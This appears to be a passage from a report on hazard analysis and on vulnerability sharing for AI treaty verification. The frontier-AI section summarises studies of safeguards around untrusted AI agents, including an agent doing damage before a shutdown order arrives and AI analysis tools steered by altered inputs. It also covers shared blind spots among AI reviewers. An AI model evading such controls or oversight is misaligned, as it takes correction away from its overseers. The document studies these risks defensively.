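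A precaution against one kind of failure can cause another. A second alarm desk protects against a corrupt or overworked reader at the first, but if both desks receive every alarm, each may leave the difficult ones to the other. The staff at both desks would be honest and following their instructions, so a worksheet that listed the desks separately would probably not reveal the problem. The treaty could avoid it by giving one desk responsibility for each alarm and telling the other to check that it reached a decision.

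STPA-Sec adapts the method to security and keeps the same basic steps. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) explains that safety and security belong together because an attacker who exploits a weakness in software or communications can make a safe system unsafe. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask, for each flaw in a decision rule, whether an adversary could have introduced it. In the treaty example, the Prover would not need to tamper with any equipment. It might lobby during the negotiations for the rule that requires a second alarm. It might also send each explanation on the last permitted day, so that the case misses the next council meeting.

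### Comparisons with fault trees and FMEA

The most favourable verdict on STPA comes from its developers, Leveson and Thomas, who write in their handbook that in every evaluation it found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson's 2026 paper says scientific evaluations and comparisons with traditional tools are only "beginning", which suggests that the earlier evidence was weaker than the handbook implies.

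*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The researchers carried out their own comparison because STPA's developers had been involved in previous comparisons with methods such as FMEA. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second used FMEA with the same documents, but without seeing the earlier results. Both analyses took about the same time.

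STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The detailed comparison matches 11 of the STPA hazards with 13 from FMEA, so STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found eight. A diagram in the paper gives nine for STPA alone, apparently because it subtracts the 13 matched FMEA hazards from the 22 STPA hazards. On either count, each method missed a substantial number of hazards that the other found.

STPA missed some hazards, including an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. That would be a serious omission in a treaty analysis, although STPA-Sec might have caught it. STPA found five unsafe interactions between components, while FMEA found only three of those five. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. The two methods found software hazards about equally often.

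The study covered one system and used one analyst for each method, so its results cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Neither analyst found any hazards from human error, probably because the braking system involves so little human input. Under a treaty, the response to an alarm consists almost entirely of human decisions, so the study provides little evidence of how STPA would perform in that setting.

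Nuclear engineers have concluded that they need both kinds of method. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, compared six approaches for digital control systems in power plants. None was sufficient on its own, according to a summary by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. EPRI then sponsored work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear research centre, to combine STPA with fault trees.

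Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, tried the combination on a hypothetical plant's system for supplying water to two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. An ordinary fault tree for the loss of both generators had 36 cut sets. Adding the unsafe control actions they found with STPA as basic events raised the number to 256.

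| Contents of the cut set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 | 14% |
| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 120 | 47% |
| Unsafe control actions only | 100 | 39% |

The sevenfold increase does not show how much more dangerous the plant was than the first tree implied, because Williams and Clark did not estimate probabilities. They also added the control actions before working out what could cause them, so some of the 220 new combinations may be close to impossible. More usefully, eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so the plant could concentrate its protection against hackers on the other ten.

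### Uses on frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses the safeguards around an AI agent that a company uses internally but does not fully trust. It finds organisational causes of failure, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown, as well as technical ones.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic company whose AI agents write much of its code. One unsafe action it identifies closely resembles the late inspection. The safety team orders an agent to stop only after the agent has done damage, because approval takes too long or the warning reaches the team late. The study is based on public documents and did not test whether these hazards occur in practice.

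Their study of companies' published safety rules found another kind of gap. The rules named somebody who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. Treaty drafters could look for similar omissions. If the council can close a case, for instance, they should specify who can reopen it.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method for finding harm that comes from ordinary variation in people's work. They describe how one set of company policies can shape code review, permissions and monitoring at once. Over several months, staff may grant more exceptions and delete alert rules that have never caught anything. Each change seems sensible, but all the safeguards weaken together. The same could happen to the example design if one committee set the alarm thresholds for all three layers. The committee would be a shared dependency even if nobody corrupted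 it and it never made an obvious mistake.

They rejected fault trees and FMEA for their own study, partly on the grounds that these methods trace harm to failed components. Engineers often do use them this way, but a basic event can also be a false assumption. In the example tree, a false reference recording (event D) defeats a sensor that works perfectly.

### Probabilities, long lists and skilled analysts

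STPA does not give probabilities. Leveson considers this appropriate, and defines risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce. That defence is reasonable for a treaty, since nobody has statistics on how often a council would ignore an alarm about secret AI training. But designers with a limited budget still have to choose between a better sensor and a larger inspectorate, and STPA's list of unsafe actions does not show which would help more.

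Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA has no step for ranking hazards. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking its results by the losses they lead to. That works well when the losses differ greatly in importance, as with a death and a late delivery. In the treaty example, most unsafe actions lead to the same loss, a missed violation, so this ranking would hardly distinguish between them.

The lists can also get very long. Mylius's demonstration had 18 hazards and at least 24 control actions. Checking each action for four types of unsafe action means at least 96 questions before anyone looks for causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the main constraint on this kind of analysis as its cost rather than its value. Mylius replies that a small effort can be worthwhile, and cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if discovered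 earlier, would probably have allowed at least four major incidents to be prevented. That is encouraging, but the estimate is Google's own and was made with hindsight.

AI tools could do much of this analysis, but they bring their own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and a system description altered to steer the results. A Verifier that relied on such a tool would need to add both the tool and whoever supplies the description to the dependency map.

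Results also depend on the analyst's skill. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners can get stuck there. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. But they might know little about how a treaty council behaves, so a diplomat or former inspector should help draw the control structure.

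STPA's diagrams can also hide single points of failure. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to label the diagram with the information that passes between controllers, not how it is physically sent. They give "Shared bus", a common data connection, as an example of a label to avoid. This keeps the diagram readable, but a control structure for the example design would show three separate monitors reporting to an analyst and would omit the library that all three use. Someone applying STPA might still discover the library in the last step, when looking for causes.

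### Putting the results together

STPA is most useful early, while negotiators are still deciding who may order an inspection and how quickly. An analysis can begin with one controller, one order and something to control, before the equipment exists. Deadlines and voting rules are also much easier to change before states have signed. FMEA becomes useful once engineers have designed particular devices, because it covers failures too detailed for a control diagram, such as a tap that silently drops data. Dependency graphs are the right tool for finding what several devices share, and fault trees for finding which combinations of failures would defeat them.

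Analysts can combine the results by adding the unsafe control actions to the fault tree as basic events, following Williams and Clark. They should keep the STPA scenarios beside the tree, since "inspection too late" means little without the list of deadlines. The dependency graph can then show whether any of these events shares a cause with a technical failure.

For example, because the council is a single point of failure, the designers might give a second body the power to order inspections. Both bodies would then have to fail to act, so the single event in the tree would become a pair. But if the dependency graph shows that both bodies learn of alarms only through the same analyst's report, that analyst is still a single point of failure. Sending the second body the original sensor data would remove the dependency, if that body had its own analyst to interpret the data.

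## How complete and repeatable these analyses are

Suppose that analysts have applied all these methods to the example design, the designers have repaired what they found, and the final report concludes that no single point of failure remains. Three kinds of error could undermine that conclusion:

- Missing branch: the analysts never thought of an event or a shared cause. The compiler (event K) was a single point of failure before anyone added it to the graph.
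- Wrong link: the events are all there, but the tree combines them incorrectly. For instance, the tree may assume that one alarm triggers an inspection when the treaty requires two, and so miss the single points of failure that the two-alarm rule creates.
- Wrong number: an analyst puts the chance of a stolen root key at 5 per cent when it is really 20.

A wrong number matters least here, because it does not change the list of minimal cut sets. Missing branches are the hardest errors to catch, because a reviewer can check a written link or number but has to think of a missing branch on their own.

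### Removing branches from a fault tree

*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. The tree listed reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many failures in 100 belonged to each branch. Some saw a version without three of the named branches, so they should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

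People who saw a fault tree with missing branches mostly did not allow for what was missing. Students who saw the full tree put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". With three branches removed, that figure should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

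Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be a particular problem for a treaty, because a respected laboratory would probably draw the first tree and busy officials would review it. Reviewers can guard against this by sketching their own tree before they look at the laboratory's.

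The participants were estimating proportions, and nobody had asked them to look for gaps. A reviewer with instructions to find omissions might do better.

### Two hospital teams and one process

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) followed up a 2009 experiment in which two hospital teams from the same English health trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 per cent of the failures appeared on both lists.

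The researchers then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident. The teams had worked through the process in detail but had not listed the possibility that a patient might not get the drug. A senior doctor who read the results afterwards noticed other failures missing from the lists, such as not checking for allergies.

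The study was small, as only 14 of the 70 people the researchers invited joined the teams. The incident reports were also incomplete, because hospital staff do not report every error. But unreported incidents could only add to the list of things the teams might have missed.

The teams' estimates were no more reliable than their lists. They expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, staff scored 34 failure modes separately before meeting. For half of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The staff agreed on scores at the meeting, and discussing them also improved the list, as staff dropped two failure modes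 and added four.

### The nuclear benchmark exercises

Hospital teams are fairly new to these methods, but nuclear engineers have used them for decades. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave several teams the same nuclear problem to see how much the results depended on the analysts. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of these exercises, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences.

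The exercise closest to a search for shared dependencies looked at common-cause failures, in which several parts fail for the same reason. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They had to identify the dependent failures, model them and quantify them. A mistake in identifying failures leaves out a branch, a mistake in modelling produces a wrong link, and a mistake in quantifying produces a wrong number.

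*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes an exercise on human error in which fifteen teams from eleven countries assessed the same tasks. Their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The teams were made up of professionals from industry, utilities and licensing bodies, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the differences.

The Joint Research Centre hoped the exercises would lead to procedures that everyone could agree on. Common procedures make results easier to compare, but teams that follow the same procedure may all overlook the same thing. Even when teams agree on a tree, the probability they calculate from it can be wrong. *Can We Trust PSA* reports that the standard calculation from minimal cut sets gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

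### How many threats analysts miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured omissions more directly. They taught 57 master's students to use STRIDE, a method in which analysts draw how data flows through a system and check each element for six types of threat, such as impersonation and tampering. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system, spending an average of 25 hours each. About 81 per cent of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only 36 per cent of the threats that applied to the system. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with more security features and found 31 per cent.

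The students missed almost two-thirds of the threats, even though they had a catalogue of threats to work from. The researchers counted omissions against that same catalogue, so the true figure would be higher if the catalogue itself left any out. Results varied widely between teams, with one overlooking two threats and another overlooking 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

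The threats analysts find depend partly on the method they use. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students tended to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, which describe how somebody could abuse each function of a system. Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, got the same result with professionals in their own workplaces. Karpati and colleagues still recommend using both methods, because misuse cases drew more attention to threats from the early stages of development.

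None of these experiments concerned a treaty, and their percentages do not carry over to AI verification. States could assign experienced specialists for months instead of students for 25 hours, which should help. But mechanics have seen thousands of cars that would not start, while almost nobody has seen an AI verification system fail. Few designs exist even as prototypes, so analysts have no incident record like the hospital's to compare their lists with. If hospital analysts miss a failure, it eventually appears in the records, but a Prover that found a missed branch would keep it secret.

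### Estimating what two teams both missed

Analysts can compare two independent lists of failure points to roughly estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 dependencies in a treaty design, team B finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. Team A found 10 of team B's 25, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the dependencies that exist, the total is 20 / 0.4, or 50. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ items and m are in common, then

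total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Together the two teams found 35 dependencies, so they missed about 15. If each missed dependency has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a single point of failure, the chance that at least one is a single point of failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. A report of "no single point of failure" from these two teams would then be slightly more likely than not to be wrong.

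The estimate is too low if the teams share blind spots. Suppose the design has another 30 dependencies that involve staff and contracts, and both teams worked only from diagrams of the equipment. Neither team could find any of the 30, so the counts would still be 20, 25 and 10, and the estimate 50. The true total would be 80, with 45 unfound, and the chance that at least one of those 45 is a single point of failure would be 90 per cent. A milder version of this problem is almost unavoidable because some dependencies are easier for everyone to see. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

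Other mistakes raise the estimate. If one team concentrates on hardware and the other on people, their lists will overlap very little even if both are thorough. The teams may also describe the same dependency in different words. If the analysts miss three of the ten matches as a result, the estimate rises from 50 to 71.

### Analyses drafted by language models

AI systems can draft a threat analysis in minutes, which makes it much easier to produce several lists of threats instead of one. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave it diagrams and descriptions of two applications that other developers had deliberately filled with security flaws. In the tool's best set-up, the threats it listed covered 65 of the 70 known flaws. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool,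 which works from a fixed library, covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in one application's AI customer support.

The result is impressive for a design-stage analysis, but the researchers did not count false positives, and an expert had to judge whether each threat matched a flaw. Most of the flaws were also of familiar kinds.

Comparisons with human analysts are less favourable. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, examined 56 threat models from six AI tools and found them particularly weak on the threats that experts had identified. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), language models found 70 to 90 per cent of the key nodes in human experts' attack graphs. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tried eight models in 52 configurations on threats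 to 5G networks and found that larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to be reliable. AI systems have improved quickly, so newer ones may well do better on all these tests.

Language models can also draft whole trees. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an application's source code and produces attack trees, averaging 240 attack steps per application. A panel of AI raters scored the trees and the other main outputs between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but accepted only 29 per cent of the matches between attack steps and known techniques. When the same model did the whole job in one go, the panel accepted 63 per cent of the matches, so the fault lay mainly in the separate matching software. The scores are a weaker check for missing branches, because an AI rater may overlook the same things as the AI that drew the tree.

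Some omissions are easy to prevent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool in which ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, order and type of unsafe action. The language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one. The same approach would suit an FMEA worksheet. However, the software can create entries only for things in the diagram, so it would create none for a vetting agency that was left out of the diagram.

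### Whether several models share blind spots

Evidence suggests that asking several other models covers fewer of one model's omissions than an analyst might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

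Later studies point the same way:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026), bringing in a reviewer from a different model family did not make the errors more independent.
- In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to list similar limitations of scientific papers, while human experts listed different ones that complemented each other.

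The study of scientific papers is the most relevant here, because listing limitations resembles listing hazards more than answering multiple-choice questions does.

In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) tested AI reviews on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, whereas Claude alone found 64 in two reviews. Both models missed the remaining 65 errors.

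Because Song knew the true number of errors, the experiment also shows how capture-recapture performs when reviewers share blind spots. The study by Adamov and colleagues allows a similar check. On the larger application, two set-ups of their tool covered 54 and 52 of the 63 known flaws, and the merged results covered 58, which implies that the two set-ups had 48 in common.

| Study | Each list | In common | Estimated total | True total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
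|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| Adamov and colleagues | 54 and 52 | 48 | 58.5 | 63 | 0.5 | 5 |

The method underestimated the number of unfound items by a factor of about four in one case and ten in the other. Song's figures are rough because software matched the findings to the planted errors and may have missed some matches. Still, when two AI-drafted lists agree almost completely, an analyst should not conclude that little remains to be found.

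Analysts can get more from several models by merging their lists of possible dependencies than by taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. In a legal test, nobody knows in advance which model to believe, but an engineer can check a proposed dependency, such as whether two devices use the same compiler, so one model's suggestion is worth following up even if the other models missed it.

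### Checks that make the finding more believable

The best starting point is to have two teams work independently, each finishing its own tree before seeing the other's. The analysts should then merge the trees and recalculate the minimal cut sets, since a single point of failure may appear only in the merged tree. Scandariato and colleagues checked the two categories with the most omissions and found no threats that the teams repeatedly forgot, which suggests that merging the teams' lists would have helped. If each team independently finds 36 per cent of threats, two teams together would find 59 per cent and four would find 83 per cent.

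The teams should have different backgrounds. Sonderen (2019) notes in *A Manual for Attack Trees* that attack trees depend heavily on personal experience. A chip engineer and a former inspector are less likely to overlook the same things than two chip engineers. Newcomers can also help, since Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found that students covered most of the threats experts had identified and added some of their own.

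Attack libraries (catalogues of known attacks) work best after the teams have made their own lists. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* argues that templates can reveal failures that an analysis from scratch overlooked. But if both teams start from the same library, they share its gaps. The ten AI flaws that Microsoft's tool missed show that the library also needs regular updates.

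Analysts have no incidents from AI treaties to learn from, but they can check whether the tree covers incidents from other fields. The original seven-event tree covers only two of five: a stolen signing key and, through the flaw in the shared library (event L), a backdoor like the one in xz Utils. It omits the extraction of keys from a server's main processor, a supplier with a secret owner, and a host that refuses to admit inspectors.

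A planted-flaw test can partly make up for the missing record. Suppose an organiser hides 20 flaws in a copy of the design documents, and a team finds 14 of them along with 28 genuine ones. If the genuine flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the team has found about 70 per cent of them too, and about 12 remain. The test is limited because the organiser can plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of.

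Physical red-teaming, in which specialists attack real equipment with permission, can find problems that are not in any document. For example, Kimpson's experiments with a current sensor showed that a sensible-looking repair could silently disable the sensor. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, and how much weight it deserves depends on how independent the attackers are. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a single point of failure remains, and each red team would find it half the time. If three independent teams find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If the three teams use the same tools and would always succeed or fail together, the chance falls only to 25 per cent.

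If analysts write down their assumptions, they can tell later when a finding no longer holds. The tree for the example design, for instance, relies on the chip vendor being foreign, which would stop being true if a company in the Prover's country bought the vendor. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, observe that analysts usually leave their assumptions implicit. The record should therefore list each assumption beside the events that depend on it and name someone to check that it still holds.

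Analysts also have to revise the tree after every design change, including repairs. A second alarm desk, a new firmware contractor or a different voting rule can each create a new dependency. Before approving a change, the designers can recalculate the minimal cut sets and compare them with the previous ones. If a new set has only one member, the change should wait until they have dealt with that single point of failure.

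## Sharing vulnerability analyses between parties that distrust each other

Designers can use a list of minimal cut sets to decide what to repair first, but a cheater can use the same list to find weaknesses to exploit. A company that analyses its own systems can keep the list from outsiders. Under a treaty, a state that wants to cheat may also have to help with the repairs, and so may need to see the list.

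Suppose the Verifier's analysts find a flaw in the network taps that the Prover could use to hide training. Let r be the chance that the Prover finds the flaw on its own, and s the chance that the two sides repair it in time if the Verifier reveals it. If the Prover exploits any flaw it knows about, the chance of exploitation is r if the Verifier stays silent and 1 − s if it speaks. Speaking is therefore safer when

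r + s > 1.

If r is 0.3 and a software update can fix the flaw, so that s is 0.9, disclosure lowers the risk from 30 to 10 per cent. If the repair means replacing hardware at every site and s is only 0.5, disclosure raises the risk from 30 to 50 per cent. AI tools that make flaws easier to find would raise r. If r rose to 0.8, disclosure would be safer even when the repair means replacing hardware.

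Each side may also want to hide flaws it finds. The taps handle the Prover's secrets, so the Verifier might hide a weakness that could help it steal them, while the Prover might hide one that could help it conceal forbidden work. But if the two states inspect each other, a state that hides a flaw so that it can cheat leaves its rival free to find the same flaw and cheat in the same way. Disclosure can also reveal how a state found the flaw. For example, a warning about one batch of chips might show that the state has an informant in the factory.

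### Authentication and certification

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they measure a warhead, because both sides must trust the measuring device. The inspectors need confidence that its readings are true, which MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) call authentication in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. The host, the state under inspection, needs confidence that the device leaks no secrets, which they call certification. Either is fairly easy alone, but doing both is harder because whoever last has the device in private could alter it, so each side wants to be last.

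Their solution has six steps:

1. The two sides design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. Any others become spares under a joint seal.
4. The inspectors examine the copies they took home in their own laboratory.
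5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is the last party to examine the copy in use privately, but it does not know in advance which copy the inspectors will choose. For example, the host might make ten copies, from which the inspectors choose one for use and three for their laboratory.

| Copies the host alters | Altered copy enters use and the laboratory finds nothing | Laboratory finds an altered copy |
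|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |

A host that has to stay hidden would find these odds unattractive. But the figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration, which is hard when the change is inside a chip. In the slides *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) warns that performance tests will not reveal a "hidden switch", which makes a device work correctly during tests but incorrectly in use. Tolk recommends buying parts and compilers anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. Tolk also suggests buying all the critical chips from a single production lot to simplify inspection, but that would make the lot a shared dependency.

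MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states are committed to the agreement. They also acknowledge that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive. An AI treaty could use random selection for network taps, but the Verifier would have to take its samples before installation. A tap that has handled the Prover's data might contain secrets, so the Prover would not let the Verifier take it away.

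### What nuclear states shared and withheld

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing weapon designs. Their solution was an information barrier, a set of shields, switches and procedures that keeps the raw measurements inside the measuring device and lets out only a yes or no. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue et al., 2001) describes a design that checks whether plutonium is present, whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed threshold. In open mode, inspectors can see all the data from unclassified samples. In secure mode, opening the device cuts the power and erases its memory.

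The first two prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see diagnostic information. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes and suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. Treaty parties that share vulnerability findings would also have to decide who can see diagnostic details, because whoever repairs a device needs more than a yes-or-no answer about its faults.

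The host country would have manufactured and certified the devices. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001) called authentication the IAEA's most challenging remaining task, because the agency could not use its normal methods. New governments in Washington and Moscow ended the initiative in 2002, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, but scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The initiative showed that rivals can design a device together, but it did not show that they would rely on it.

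The United Kingdom and Norway began their own joint project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, so the team first replaced plutonium with cobalt-60, which is not sensitive from a weapon-design point of view. According to the UK government, this let both sides discuss every technical problem freely. The team later wrote two versions of the device's software, one in a high-level language and one in low-level assembly code, to see which was easier to authenticate.

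A 2010 exercise between the United Kingdom and Norway shows how secrecy can block a vulnerability analysis, even between friendly states in a rehearsal. British staff played the host and Norwegians the inspectors. The host supplied and operated the equipment, but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to the UK government (2012). The host refused to describe how its warhead containers were built. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors could not assess how vulnerable the seals and the radiation detector were, and left without a suitable inspection strategy. The two countries concluded that states might exchange some classified information, such as how a facility protects its buildings, and then change the protection to compensate.

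The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2014, extended this kind of work to more than 25 states with and without nuclear weapons. In 2019, France and Germany ran an exercise for the partnership in which inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock warhead. A group this large can develop procedures that many states understand, but it can't share the secrets that a full vulnerability analysis would need. Russia and China attended early meetings as observers but did not become full partners, so the partnership provides little evidence about sharing between rivals.

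An AI treaty could use a small public model as a stand-in, as cobalt-60 stood in for weapons material. A joint team could test taps and sensors on that model, so neither side would have to reveal its own models. The team would still need details of the real sites to find shared guards, cables and power supplies.

### How easily seals fail, and who was told

Random selection depends on seals to protect the spares and the chosen copy. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years testing seals. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports on 244 designs, 46 of them in use for nuclear safeguards. For every design, the team managed to remove the seal and then restore or replace it without leaving evidence an inspector would notice.

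| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each later attack | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar of price adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack. These times show that an intact seal is weak evidence on its own. They exclude the practice an attacker needs and the problem of reaching a guarded seal, so they do not show that a treaty site would be easy to enter. About 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison, and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones.

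The team published its results instead of restricting them to governments. Los Alamos National Laboratory issued a press release on an earlier round of tests, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered 198 more seals. *Tamper Detection for Safeguards and Treaty Monitoring* (Johnston, 2001) is also available in Russian. The 2006 article gives mostly averages and broad types of attack, which is enough to warn users without revealing how to defeat a particular safeguards seal.

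Johnston (2005), in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*, turned this judgement into a score. Users rate a flaw on 18 factors, such as how obvious it is and how cheaply its owners could fix it, for up to 2,800 points. The higher the percentage, the stronger the case for publishing the details rather than giving a private warning. The discovery by Johnston's team that civilian satellite navigation receivers accept false signals scored 69 per cent, which supports publishing some of the details. The team had done so before it devised the score, so this example is a weak test of the method, which Johnston describes as only a starting point.

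The score also assumes that defenders and attackers are different people. A flaw in treaty equipment would lose points because few organisations use the equipment and everyone knows who the adversary is. The score would probably favour warning the defenders privately, but one of those defenders is the adversary. A vague warning would not solve this because, according to Johnston, security managers rarely act until somebody describes or demonstrates the attack in detail.

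Negotiators may also prefer not to learn about a measure's weaknesses. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) observes that measures that only look secure are easier to negotiate, and can stand in for rigorous ones until states agree on those. An honest vulnerability analysis could embarrass a government that had told its public that such a measure was reliable.

### Disclosure rules in computing

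Software researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the manufacturer, agree on a deadline, and publish once users can install a fix. Without a deadline, the manufacturer may leave the flaw in place. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. Johnston notes that coordinated disclosure works less well for physical devices, whose makers often cannot reach their customers, let alone send them a fix over the internet.

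American government agencies decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence or police work. They do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, and consider how many people the flaw endangers, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is. Keeping a flaw is risky because a tool that exploits it can be stolen. In April 2017, an unknown group published a tool for breaking into Windows computers that it had stolen from the National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a repair a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers.

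Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Outside analysts have traced how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage.

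Neither country's rules for handling flaws suit a treaty. If a Chinese company made part of a tap, the Chinese government could learn of a flaw within two days, while a Chinese researcher might break the law by telling the American inspectors. American officials could learn of the same flaw and decide to keep it secret. The treaty would therefore need a clause exempting flaws in its equipment from both countries' rules. Even then, neither side could confirm that the other's intelligence agencies were obeying the clause.

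### Comparing lists without revealing them

The two sides can answer some questions without exchanging their findings. For example, their computers in the trusted cluster should have few components in common, but neither side wants to hand over its component list. Private set intersection lets them count the shared components without revealing the lists to each other.

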